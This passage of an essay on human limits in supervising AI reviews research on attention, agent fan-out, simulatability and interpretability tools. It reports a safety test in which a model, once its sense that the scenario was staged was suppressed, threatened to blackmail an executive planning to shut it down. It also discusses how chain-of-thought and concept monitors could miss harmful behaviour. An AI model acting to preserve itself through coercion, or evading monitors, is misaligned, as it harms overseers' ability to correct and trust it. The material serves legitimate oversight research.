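Zheng and Meister think a brain implant would not remove the bottleneck. They predict that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes such implants, would communicate through one at about 10 bits per second and could just as well use a telephone. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not involved in their work, told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass it". So far, brain-computer interfaces have been slower than hands. The best handwriting implant that Zheng and Meister cite produced 90 characters a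 minute, or 1.5 bits per second. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* found that people managed less than 0.5 bits per second with a brain-computer interface, against roughly 5 to 6 with a mouse.

Zheng and Meister also review evidence that people can pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters, who would benefit from considering several moves in parallel, consider them one at a time. Someone who supervises five agents is therefore switching between them rather than watching all five at once.

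### Reading and watching

Much of the work of supervising AI systems is reading. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies, with 18,573 participants in total, and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute and fiction at 260. These rates are for following ordinary prose. Checking for mistakes and reading code are slower.

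Other supervisors mostly watch and wait for something to go wrong. Norman Mackworth studied this in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after the Royal Air Force found that radar operators missed signals during long watches. He sat people in front of a blank clock face for two hours. A pointer moved one step each second, but 12 times every half-hour it jumped two steps, and the observer had to press a key in response. Observers missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in the second, and they did not recover. They did better when they alternated half-hours of watching and rest, or when the experimenter told them after each jump whether they had caught it.

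Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argue in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that monitoring is tiring because it takes mental effort, not just because it is dull. They cite studies in which people rated it as mentally demanding. People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If this carries over to AI, a more reliable system will have fewer failures, but its overseer will miss a larger share of them.

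### How many agents can one person supervise?

Fan-out is the number of machines or agents one person can supervise at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied people controlling several robots, gave a simple formula for it in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003). Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it. The formula is

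fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The extra 1 is the robot that the person is dealing with at the moment.

If an AI agent runs for 40 minutes unattended and then needs 10 minutes of attention, its fan-out is 40/10 + 1, or 5. The supervisor spends the first 10 minutes with agent one, the next 10 with agent two, and so on. At minute 50 the supervisor finishes with agent five, just as agent one completes its 40-minute run.

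If checking takes longer, the number drops quickly. A faster agent reduces it too, as the last row of the table shows.

| Unattended run | Check | Fan-out | Most jobs one person can check per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 min | 10 min | 5 | 6 |
| 40 min | 20 min | 3 | 3 |
| 40 min | 40 min | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 min | 10 min | 2 | 6 |

The last column is more useful. With 10-minute checks, a person can check six jobs an hour, whether they come from five slow agents or two fast ones. Faster agents don't raise that limit, so one person can check more work only if each check is shorter.

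The formula also gives a best case, because it assumes that the agents take turns finishing. If the running and checking times instead vary randomly around averages of 40 and 10 minutes, several agents will sometimes finish together, and at other times none will need attention. With five agents and the exponential distribution that is standard in queueing calculations, each job waits an average of about 12 minutes for the supervisor, even though the supervisor is idle for a fifth of the day.

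Neglect time is also easy to overestimate for AI agents. It should measure how long an agent can safely go without attention, which may be much shorter than how long it can run. An agent that works for 40 minutes without asking for help could have deleted the wrong folder in the third minute.

How short could a check be? *Leverage Laws* (2026) splits an exchange between a person and an agent into two parts. If the exchange involves I bits in total, and a share α of them goes from the person to the agent, the time it takes is

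t = αI / ρ_in + (1 − α)I / ρ_out,

where ρ_in is the rate at which the person can express information and ρ_out is the rate at which the person can absorb it. Suppose the agent writes a 2,000-word report and the supervisor types a 100-word reply. At Zheng and Meister's 5 bits per word, the report has 10,000 bits and the reply has 500. Brysbaert's reading speed comes to about 20 bits per second, and typing is about 10. The exchange therefore takes 10,000/20 + 500/10 = 550 seconds, or just over 9 minutes. Nearly all of a 10-minute check would go on reading and typing, which leaves less than a minute to think about whether the report is right.

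### Reading everything one agent writes

To avoid relying on summaries, a supervisor could try to read all of an agent's output, including its chain of thought. If the agent writes 50 text fragments per second around the clock, and four fragments make three words, it produces 2,250 words a minute, or 3.24 million a day. These assumptions are illustrative, and a real agent may be faster or may spend much of its time waiting for tools.

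Suppose also that a full-time reader reads for six hours a day at 238 words a minute, which comes to 85,680 words. Keeping up with one agent would take 38 such readers each day, or about 53 employees if each works five days a week. If careful checking takes four times as long as reading, the number needed each day rises from 38 to about 150. An agent that writes only half the time would need half as many readers.

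Few people would propose overseeing an agent this way, and most of those words would be routine. But the example shows that no plausible improvement in reading speed would solve the problem, since one agent would still need 19 readers even if everyone read twice as fast.

### What stretches, and what does not

People can greatly increase how much a chunk contains. Miller describes an experiment by Sidney Smith, who taught people to rename groups of binary digits. Grouped in threes, the sequence 101000100111001110 becomes 101 000 100 111 001 110, and replacing each group with a number leaves only 504716 to remember. Twenty people learned such schemes in 5 or 10 minutes, and all could then remember more binary digits. The gain was smaller than Smith had expected because the translation was not yet automatic. Smith then drilled himself until he could repeat about 40 binary digits, more than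 four times the usual span.

Smith's trick combined notation with expertise, and both depend on the material. Groups of three bits can be renamed without losing information, but expertise helps only where familiar patterns recur. Zheng and Meister note that expert typists slow down drastically when typing random characters. Similarly, an experienced programmer may take in conventional code at a glance but have to read unusual code line by line. If AI systems work in unfamiliar ways, existing expertise will help less until people learn the new patterns.

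External memory helps in a different way, by reducing how much a person has to remember. Cowan excludes experiments in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can then empty their working memory and refill it. Outside the laboratory, a page of notes lets people do the same. A reviewer with a written list of 50 requirements can check them one by one, so the limit of four chunks hardly matters. The list helps much less if a fault appears only when someone considers five of the requirements together.

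A team has more attention than one person, and Gaube and colleagues recommend spreading oversight across operators, domain experts, developers and compliance officers. But team members also have to keep one another informed, and the number of possible pairs rises from 10 among 5 people to 703 among the 38 readers. A coordinator can make most of those conversations unnecessary. If each reader wrote a 500-word daily summary, the coordinator could read all 38 in about 80 minutes. This works well for a mistake on a single page, but badly when a harmless-looking remark on one reader's page matters only because of a remark on another reader's page, since neither reader has a reason to mention it in the summary.

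The fixed limits are mostly on attention and time. A person can follow one train of thought, hold a handful of chunks and read a few hundred words a minute, and training does not raise any of these by the factor of ten or more that the reading example would require. Rest breaks and feedback slow the decline in vigilance, but breaks use up more staff time. It is much easier to change what the chunks contain, how many variables a reviewer has to consider together and how long a check takes, because these depend on how the work is divided and presented. The limit of four interacting variables applies only to problems that nobody has found a way to break up.

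## How is a person's understanding of a model tested?

Narrow attention and a small working memory matter for oversight only if they stop people from understanding the systems they supervise. Asking people whether they understand a model is a poor test of whether they do. Researchers usually give them an input instead and see whether they can predict what the model will do with it.

### Simulatability

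One measure of understanding is simulatability, which Lipton (2016) defines strictly in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind a prediction in a "reasonable" time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits are tight enough that its meaning can vary by only several orders of magnitude.

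Lipton thinks that whether people can understand a model depends on its size. People often say that they can understand linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, but not neural networks. Yet a linear model with enough inputs fails his test, as does a long enough list of rules, and a compact neural network may do better than either. He also separates the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions in a row can have about a million endpoints, too many for anyone to take in, but each prediction needs only 20 answers, so a loan officer could follow any single decision without understanding the whole tree.

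Most experiments use a looser version, in which it doesn't matter how people arrive at their prediction. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed one such task, forward simulation, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). People see an input and an explanation, and have to predict the model's output, even if it is wrong. If the model mistakes a husky for a wolf, "wolf" is the right answer. Part of the appeal is surely that the task is easy to mark, since the experimenter only has to run the model. Researchers can also use it to compare very different models and explanations on one scale.

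The details still vary from study to study. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists. Some researchers measure how far a person's estimate is from the model's output, and others count correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Developers may also try to make a model understandable without testing people. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes limiting the depth of decision trees to ensure that they are simulatable. This is a sensible design rule, but it assumes that someone knows at what depth a tree becomes too hard to simulate.

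### Rules about aliens

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) measured how much harder explanations are to use when they are more complex. The researchers gave people written rules about which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. People used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or judge whether changing one fact would affect whether it was correct. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed results from only 367, mostly because the others failed the practice questions.

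Each extra line of rules added about 1 second to the time people took, and each newly defined concept added about 6 seconds. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept was named and defined separately than when it was written out inside the rules. This need not contradict Miller's finding that familiar units make material easier to remember, because his subjects had already learned their units, whereas these participants had only just met theirs. Lage and colleagues suggest that the separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

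Complexity had no significant effect on accuracy. The rules stayed on the screen and participants knew that accuracy came first, so they seem to have responded to complexity by taking longer rather than making more mistakes. They took longer and made more errors on questions about changed facts than on prediction. That is a little worrying, because much of an overseer's job is to ask what would happen if something were different. However, the longest rule set had only ten lines and the screening removed people who struggled, so the study can't show where accuracy would start to fall.

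### Pricing apartments

It seems natural that people who can see how a model works will be better at catching its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some had a model with two inputs,

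price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet,

and others had one with eight. Some saw the weights, while others saw a black box that gave only the price. The researchers chose the apartments so that, with one exception, both models gave the same rounded price. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the model looked.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the open two-input model predicted its output best, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw all eight weights did worst, behind even the people with black boxes. An eight-input linear model is tiny, and Halford's limit of four interacting variables doesn't apply because its inputs don't interact. Anyone shown the weights could have got every prediction right with a calculator and some patience. The result shows what people do in a short online task that paid $2.50, and busy reviewers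 may behave similarly.

One apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and badly overpriced the apartment. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US median.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the strange apartment. Predicting the model accurately may also have made people's own estimates worse. In these two experiments, participants guessed what price the model would predict before giving their own. Those who understood the model guessed a very high price and may have kept their own estimate close to it. Those with a black box wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they started from a lower, more sensible price.

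Later experiments support this account. In the third, 1,000 people estimated prices before they saw any model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, seeing the weights again made people worse at this if they received no help, but made no significant difference if they were warned that the apartment was unusual. The problem was therefore probably attention and presentation, which a better screen can fix. Although seeing the weights hindered people who judged one apartment after another, it helped the researchers, who studied the model in advance. They point out that the weights made it obvious to them that the model would overvalue bathrooms.

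### Do explanations help?

Nobody can understand a large network just by reading its weights, so developers offer explanations of individual outputs. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on 32 students who had taken a computer science or statistics course. The students predicted whether one network would call a film review positive or negative, and whether another would put a person's income above $50,000. The researchers ensured that each network was wrong as often as it was right, so that students could not succeed by giving the true answer. The students made predictions first without explanations and then with them.

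Students began at about 63% accuracy on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME, a method that approximates the network around one example with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on incomes by about 11 percentage points. Showing students the most similar case the network had learned raised accuracy by about 10 points when they had to predict the effect of altering an input. Both results are tentative, because they were the only significant ones among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one if none of the methods worked.

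A student can understand an explanation and still mispredict the model because the explanation is flawed. In one case, a network rated the sentence "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. When the researchers changed three words, the rating flipped to negative. LIME's explanation had given all three words tiny weights, so a student who understood it would have expected no change. Only 7 of 13 responses to this item were correct.

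Students also rated how well each explanation showed the network's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted who would get the answer right. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with anywhere from a 2.9-point fall in accuracy to a 5.2-point rise. Lage and colleagues, however, found that people preferred the rules they could use faster. People may therefore feel they understand something because it took little effort, which is a poor reason to approve an AI system.

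Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger test with image networks and heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Of 1,150 participants, 723 passed the screening. Each studied 15 pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers to new ones. The researchers left out the heat maps during the test so that participants could not infer the answers from them.

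One network was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people who had trained with the best heat maps predicted its answers correctly 84% of the time, against 63% for people who had trained without any. On a task with two families of leaves, people who had trained with the best heat maps scored 86%, against 79% for those without. But when a network confused two species of fox, none of the six kinds of heat map helped people predict its answers.

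Colin and colleagues think this is because a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the network but not which feature of that part mattered. The location is enough when the clue is snow, but if the map highlights a fox's ear, people still don't know whether the shape, size or colour mattered. Developers usually judge heat maps by their faithfulness, roughly how much the network's output changes when someone removes the highlighted pixels. The more faithful maps were no more useful to people, and possibly slightly less useful.

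### Language models

Testing how well people can predict a language model is harder because its output is open-ended text. No one can be expected to predict a paragraph word for word, so an experimenter has to pick some feature of it, such as whether the model will refuse a request. People may predict one feature well and another badly.

Language models can also write explanations of their own answers, and researchers test these explanations by changing the input. Suppose a model recommends a train and writes that it did so because the traveller hates flying. If the input is changed so that the traveller loves flying, a reader would expect a different recommendation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues, who found that models do not consistently explain themselves when the input changes in this way. It also cites 2025 work by Limpijankit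 and colleagues, in which explanations helped more on tasks that depend on skill than on those that depend on knowledge.

Experiments with people are hard to run at scale, so some researchers now use language models as participants instead. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, these models can bypass explanations, so a high score need not mean that the explanation was good. Even a score that did reflect the explanation's quality would show only that one language model can predict another, which is useful but tells us little about human limits.

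### Predicting without knowing why

A person can also predict a model's outputs perfectly and still miss what is wrong with it. Lipton describes a model that estimated the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Anyone could learn that pattern from a few examples. The pattern arose because doctors had treated asthma patients more aggressively, so fewer of them died. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have given these patients less of the treatment that was saving them.

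Working through the arithmetic would not have revealed this either, because the reason lay in the hospital's past decisions, not the model's parameters. Simulatability measures whether people know what a model will do, but an overseer also needs to know whether the model's action is the right one.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

A more formal approach needs no test subjects and uses the length of a proof to measure understanding. To show that any two even numbers below 1,000 have an even sum, someone could check all 250,000 pairs or give a one-line argument that covers every case. Only someone who knows why the claim is true can give the short proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to neural networks. They use an explanation of a network to prove that the network's accuracy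 is above some level, and they rate the explanation higher if the proof is shorter or guarantees a higher accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has about 8,300 parameters, and on average they are right 99.9% of the time. The researchers worked out the networks' method by examining their parameters. A network gives each number a share of its attention, which is about 3.4 times larger for each increase of 1 in the number's value, and then copies whatever it attends to. With the inputs 12, 40, 7 and 41, for example, 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40, so the network outputs 41.

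They then wrote proofs that used different amounts of this explanation. A proof must use the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out.

| What the proof uses | Accuracy it guarantees | Computer operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
| The network's division into three parts | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| The whole explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

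The last proof is about 67 million times shorter than the first, but it guarantees much less than the network achieves. The explanation is roughly right but leaves out a lot. Without the further insight that some components barely vary with some of the inputs, the guarantee falls to 34.9% for about the same amount of work.

The main obstacle was noise. Simplifying each part of a network introduces small errors, which usually partly cancel out. If 100 parts each add an error of 1 in a random direction, the total is typically about 10, but a proof that can't show why the errors cancel has to allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network at once, the worst case grew so large that the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up. If so, this would be a real example of something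 Yampolskiy argued for in the abstract, that some facts about a network can't be compressed into an explanation.

Their networks also lacked MLPs, a standard type of layer in language models that is harder to simplify. People can merge a stack of purely linear layers into one, but not when there are nonlinear steps in between. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains just one such layer, in a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had checked what the layer does by trying every input, and Yip and colleagues showed how it works. Each unit computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and the layer adds up these areas to estimate an integral. This explanation allowed them to bound the layer's error without trying every input, and the pattern held in another 150 networks.

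The measure works well for settling disagreements between researchers. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare rival explanations of networks trained on another mathematical task, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs of better guarantees. However, a proof needs an exact definition of success, which is easy to write for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving sound legal advice. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. A particular person may still be unable to follow an accurate, simple explanation; even the shortest proof in the table takes a computer 2 million steps.

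### Is there a size at which understanding ends?

None of these tests establishes a number of parameters beyond which people stop understanding a model. The experiments with people varied the number of rules, the number of inputs and the type of explanation, but did not repeat the same question for larger and larger networks. The participants were also beginners. Those in the heat-map study spent 5 to 8 minutes on it, while a professional overseer might work with one system for years.

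The results also suggest that no single model size marks the limit of human understanding. People who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none, so an untrained person can fail to make sense of even a very small model's internals. Specialists needed a research project to explain a network of 8,300 parameters, and the accuracy their shortest useful proof could guarantee was still well below the network's true accuracy. Yet a husky detector with millions of parameters had mostly learned to detect snow, so ordinary people could predict its output 84% of the time after looking at 15 pictures.

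## Have the insides of large models already outgrown human understanding?

Nobody can yet explain a whole large language model from its parameters. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, compares the study of these models to neuroscience. He writes that researchers can find "little mechanisms" inside a model but that "its overall action evades a description we can fully understand". This may be because models have passed a limit of the human mind, or because the tools for studying them are still immature. We can get some idea of which is true by looking at how much researchers have explained as models have grown, and what stopped them from explaining more.

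### Features, circuits and interventions

A typical neuron, or unit, in a language model responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret on its own. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so there aren't enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Instead, a concept corresponds to a direction, a particular pattern of activity across many neurons. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

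Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose a tiny network represents three concepts with these patterns:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tuesday | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, one can multiply each neuron's activity by the concept's number for that neuron and add the results to get a score. When a text mentions only a dog, the activities are 1 and 0, so "dog" scores 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5. If later parts of the network ignore negative scores, they respond only to the dog. When a text mentions a dog and a bridge, the two patterns add up to activities of 0.5 and 0.87, and both concepts score only about 0.5. The arrangement therefore works well as long as few concepts are present at once. But someone who studied neuron 2 alone would learn only that it has something to do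 with bridges and Tuesdays.

In a real network, researchers have to discover the directions. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activity x as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Each d is a feature's direction, and each a is how active that feature is. Training penalises the autoencoder for reconstructing x badly and for using many features at once, so it tends to find features that are each active in only a few contexts. A person can then read the passages that activate a feature most and give it a label, such as "Texas".

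The next step is to find out how features affect one another. A circuit is a group of features or other components that together produce some behaviour. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they gave it "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". They found that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to make "Austin" more likely.

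A diagram like this is only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by changing the network's activity partway through the calculation. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced "Texas" with "California", the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have done that. However, they also found a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" operating alongside the two-step route, so the two-step explanation is correct but incomplete, even for a question this easy.

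### From one sentence pattern to millions of features

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang and colleagues, describes the best-known early circuit in a real language model, GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million parameters. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model continues with "Anna". Wang's team explained this with a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads detect that one name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

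On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name. But when the researchers disabled the heads that did most of the copying, other heads took over the copying. Removing a part may therefore not show what it does, since removing even an important part can have little effect.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many. They report finding the heads that select a letter when the model answers a multiple-choice question. The tools worked at that size, but it was harder to say what the heads were doing. They seemed to use an answer's position in the list, such as "third item". When the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, position explained only part of the heads' behaviour.

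Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic then catalogued features in one layer of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). Their largest sparse autoencoder had 34 million features, including some for famous landmarks, errors in computer code and deception. Even this set was incomplete, since the model could list every London borough but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

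Between 2022 and 2024, researchers were able to apply their tools to larger models, but how much they could explain grew far less than the models did. Wang's team had a fairly complete account of one behaviour in a small model, and Lieberum's team had a partial account of one behaviour in a large model. Templeton's team had labelled millions of parts of a model but had no full account of how the model used them.

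### Could people read 34 million features?

A list of 34 million features sounds far beyond human capacity, but it isn't. At one minute per feature, reading them all would take

34,000,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 567,000 hours.

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 283 person-years, so 283 people could finish within a year. The real job would be smaller, because about 65% of these features never became active in Templeton's sample of text. The remaining 12 million would take about 100 person-years. A minute may be too short to judge a subtle feature, but a large organisation could manage even ten minutes for each.

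Much of the labelling can also be automated. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in an older model, GPT-2 XL, and describe what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then had to predict the neuron's activity on other passages from the description alone. It produced descriptions for all 307,200 neurons, but only a little over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Neurons are hard to describe because so many of them respond to several things, and descriptions of features tend to score better.

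Connections between features are a much bigger problem than the features themselves. Among 34 million features there are about 578 trillion possible pairs, and checking them all at one minute each would take about 4.8 billion person-years. Nobody would need to check every pair, because most pairs never interact and fewer than 300 of Templeton's features were typically active at any one point in a text. But 300 active features still form 44,850 possible pairs, and some behaviours depend on more than two features at once.

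A feature's role can also change with the context. One of the "Texas" features in the Dallas example usually responds to law and government in Texas. That part of its meaning was largely irrelevant to naming the capital, though it could matter a lot to another question. Someone who had read every feature's label would therefore still not know how the model produces its answers.

### Tracing one answer at a time

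Lindsey and colleagues dealt with this by studying one output at a time. They built an approximate copy of Haiku, with 30 million features in place of some of its neurons. For a given prompt, a program draws a graph of how the active features influence one another and removes the features that contribute little. Researchers then group related features by hand, so dozens of them may become a single box labelled "Texas". This is much like Miller's chunking and serves the same purpose. The researchers found the raw graphs of little use until they built an interactive screen for exploring them.

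Before Haiku began the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successes and warn that even these show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, a trained person can often spot a key mechanism within 10 minutes and get the overall picture in 1–2 hours, though checking it may take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that this work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of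 words.

Each graph explains one output fragment. The agent in the earlier reading example writes 50 fragments a second, or 4.32 million a day. If each took an hour to trace, tracing them all would require 720,000 people working six hours every day, and they would still fail to explain most of the fragments. In practice, an overseer would trace only a few important decisions, such as the one to delete a folder, and would first have to work out which decisions those were.

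Some of the failures come from the tool rather than a limit of the human mind. The copy doesn't reproduce the model exactly, and the researchers represent the difference with "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. Their method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. Better tools might fix both problems.

The model's own complexity may be harder to overcome. Lindsey and colleagues write that people can apparently describe the mechanisms faithfully only with "an overwhelmingly large causal graph". Simplified accounts almost always leave something out. Gross and colleagues found a similar problem in much smaller networks, where shorter explanations guaranteed less of the network's accuracy.

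However, larger models are not harder to understand in every way. The proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model, so someone who understands how Haiku represents "the opposite of small" in English also knows part of how it does so in French and Chinese. If larger models reuse more of their parts, the number of mechanisms people need to learn may grow more slowly than the number of parameters.

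### Disappointing results and narrower goals

Features would be more convincing if they helped people do something useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders helped detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. A linear probe, which is a much simpler method, did better. It is a weighted sum of the network's activity that researchers fit to labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

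*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results. Sparse autoencoders at first seemed promising for tasks such as spotting misleading patterns in data, but simple methods that didn't use them performed about as well.

These studies test whether the features are useful. A more basic question is whether they are the features the network uses, which is hard to test because nobody has a list of the true ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they captured about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore describe a network's activity fairly well using the wrong features. Artificial data may differ from a real network's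 activity, so the 7–9% figure should not be applied directly to Claude. But the result suggests that the counting example is optimistic, since people could spend 283 years labelling features and still have the wrong list.

A probe avoids this problem because it isn't meant to explain the network. But researchers have to decide what to look for and supply labelled examples of it, so a probe is a sensible way to look for harmful requests but a poor way to discover a problem nobody has thought of. It may also detect information that the network contains but doesn't use.

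In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and others on the Google DeepMind team say they have turned away from attempting near-complete reverse-engineering of models. They now prefer to choose specific safety problems and measure whether their methods help solve them. Other researchers train new networks to be sparse and readable from the start. Some of the people best placed to pursue full understanding no longer think it is the best use of their time, though this does not prove that it is impossible.

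### The words a model is ready to say

More recently, researchers have looked for a small part of a model's activity that people can read easily. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. For each word in the model's vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that word, now or later, on average over 1,000 sample texts. They could then turn the activity at any point into a ranked list of words.

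Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared on the list, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained it. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

This suits human limits, because the model has only about 25 such concepts active at a time. A person can read a list that long in seconds, and a computer can produce it with little computation. But these patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity. At least some of the rest is useful, since the model can still write fluently and recall simple facts when researchers remove the most active of these patterns, but its performance on multi-step reasoning falls almost to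 zero.

One experiment shows how a model can use information outside this readable part. The researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who read only the list of words would have predicted the wrong language for the continuation.

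Anthropic has already learned useful things from the method. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and could have blackmailed an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list before it had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour in the original test may therefore have depended partly on signs that the scenario was staged. An evaluator who saw only the model's answers would have missed this.

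Gurnee and colleagues point out that monitoring a model by reading these words could miss a harmful behaviour, which might become so well practised that it bypasses them, just as writing Spanish does. A plan might also involve a concept that has no single-word name. Some of the lists make no sense to the researchers, and even a clear list leaves out how the concepts relate. If it contains "user", "lie" and "protect", the model may be about to lie to protect the user, or to protect the user from someone else's lie.

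*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments Anthropic invited from outside experts. One of these experts, Nanda, repeated the main experiments on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and got the same core results. He expects the method to be useful for suggesting hypotheses but to produce many false alarms. He does not think it will reliably flag everything important, and says that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

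Other methods describe a network's activity in full sentences, usually with the help of another model. According to Gurnee and colleagues, these descriptions can express relationships that a list of words can't, but they take much more compute to produce and are more likely to include made-up details. A fluent but false description could be worse for an overseer than a list that makes no obvious sense, because the overseer would have no reason to doubt it.

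### The chain of thought

Reading the chain of thought is much easier than any of this. An overseer can do it without special training, and it works for long tasks, which the graphs do not cover.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, calls monitoring a model's chain of thought "a unique opportunity for AI safety", but says that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

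Pachocki explains why developers thought they could trust a model's chain of thought. If they reward the model only for its results and never for how its reasoning reads, training gives it no direct incentive to hide anything in that reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues report in *Monitoring Monitorability* that reading the chain of thought has been effective for detecting misbehaviour, but they warn that this might not last as developers change their training methods or build larger systems.

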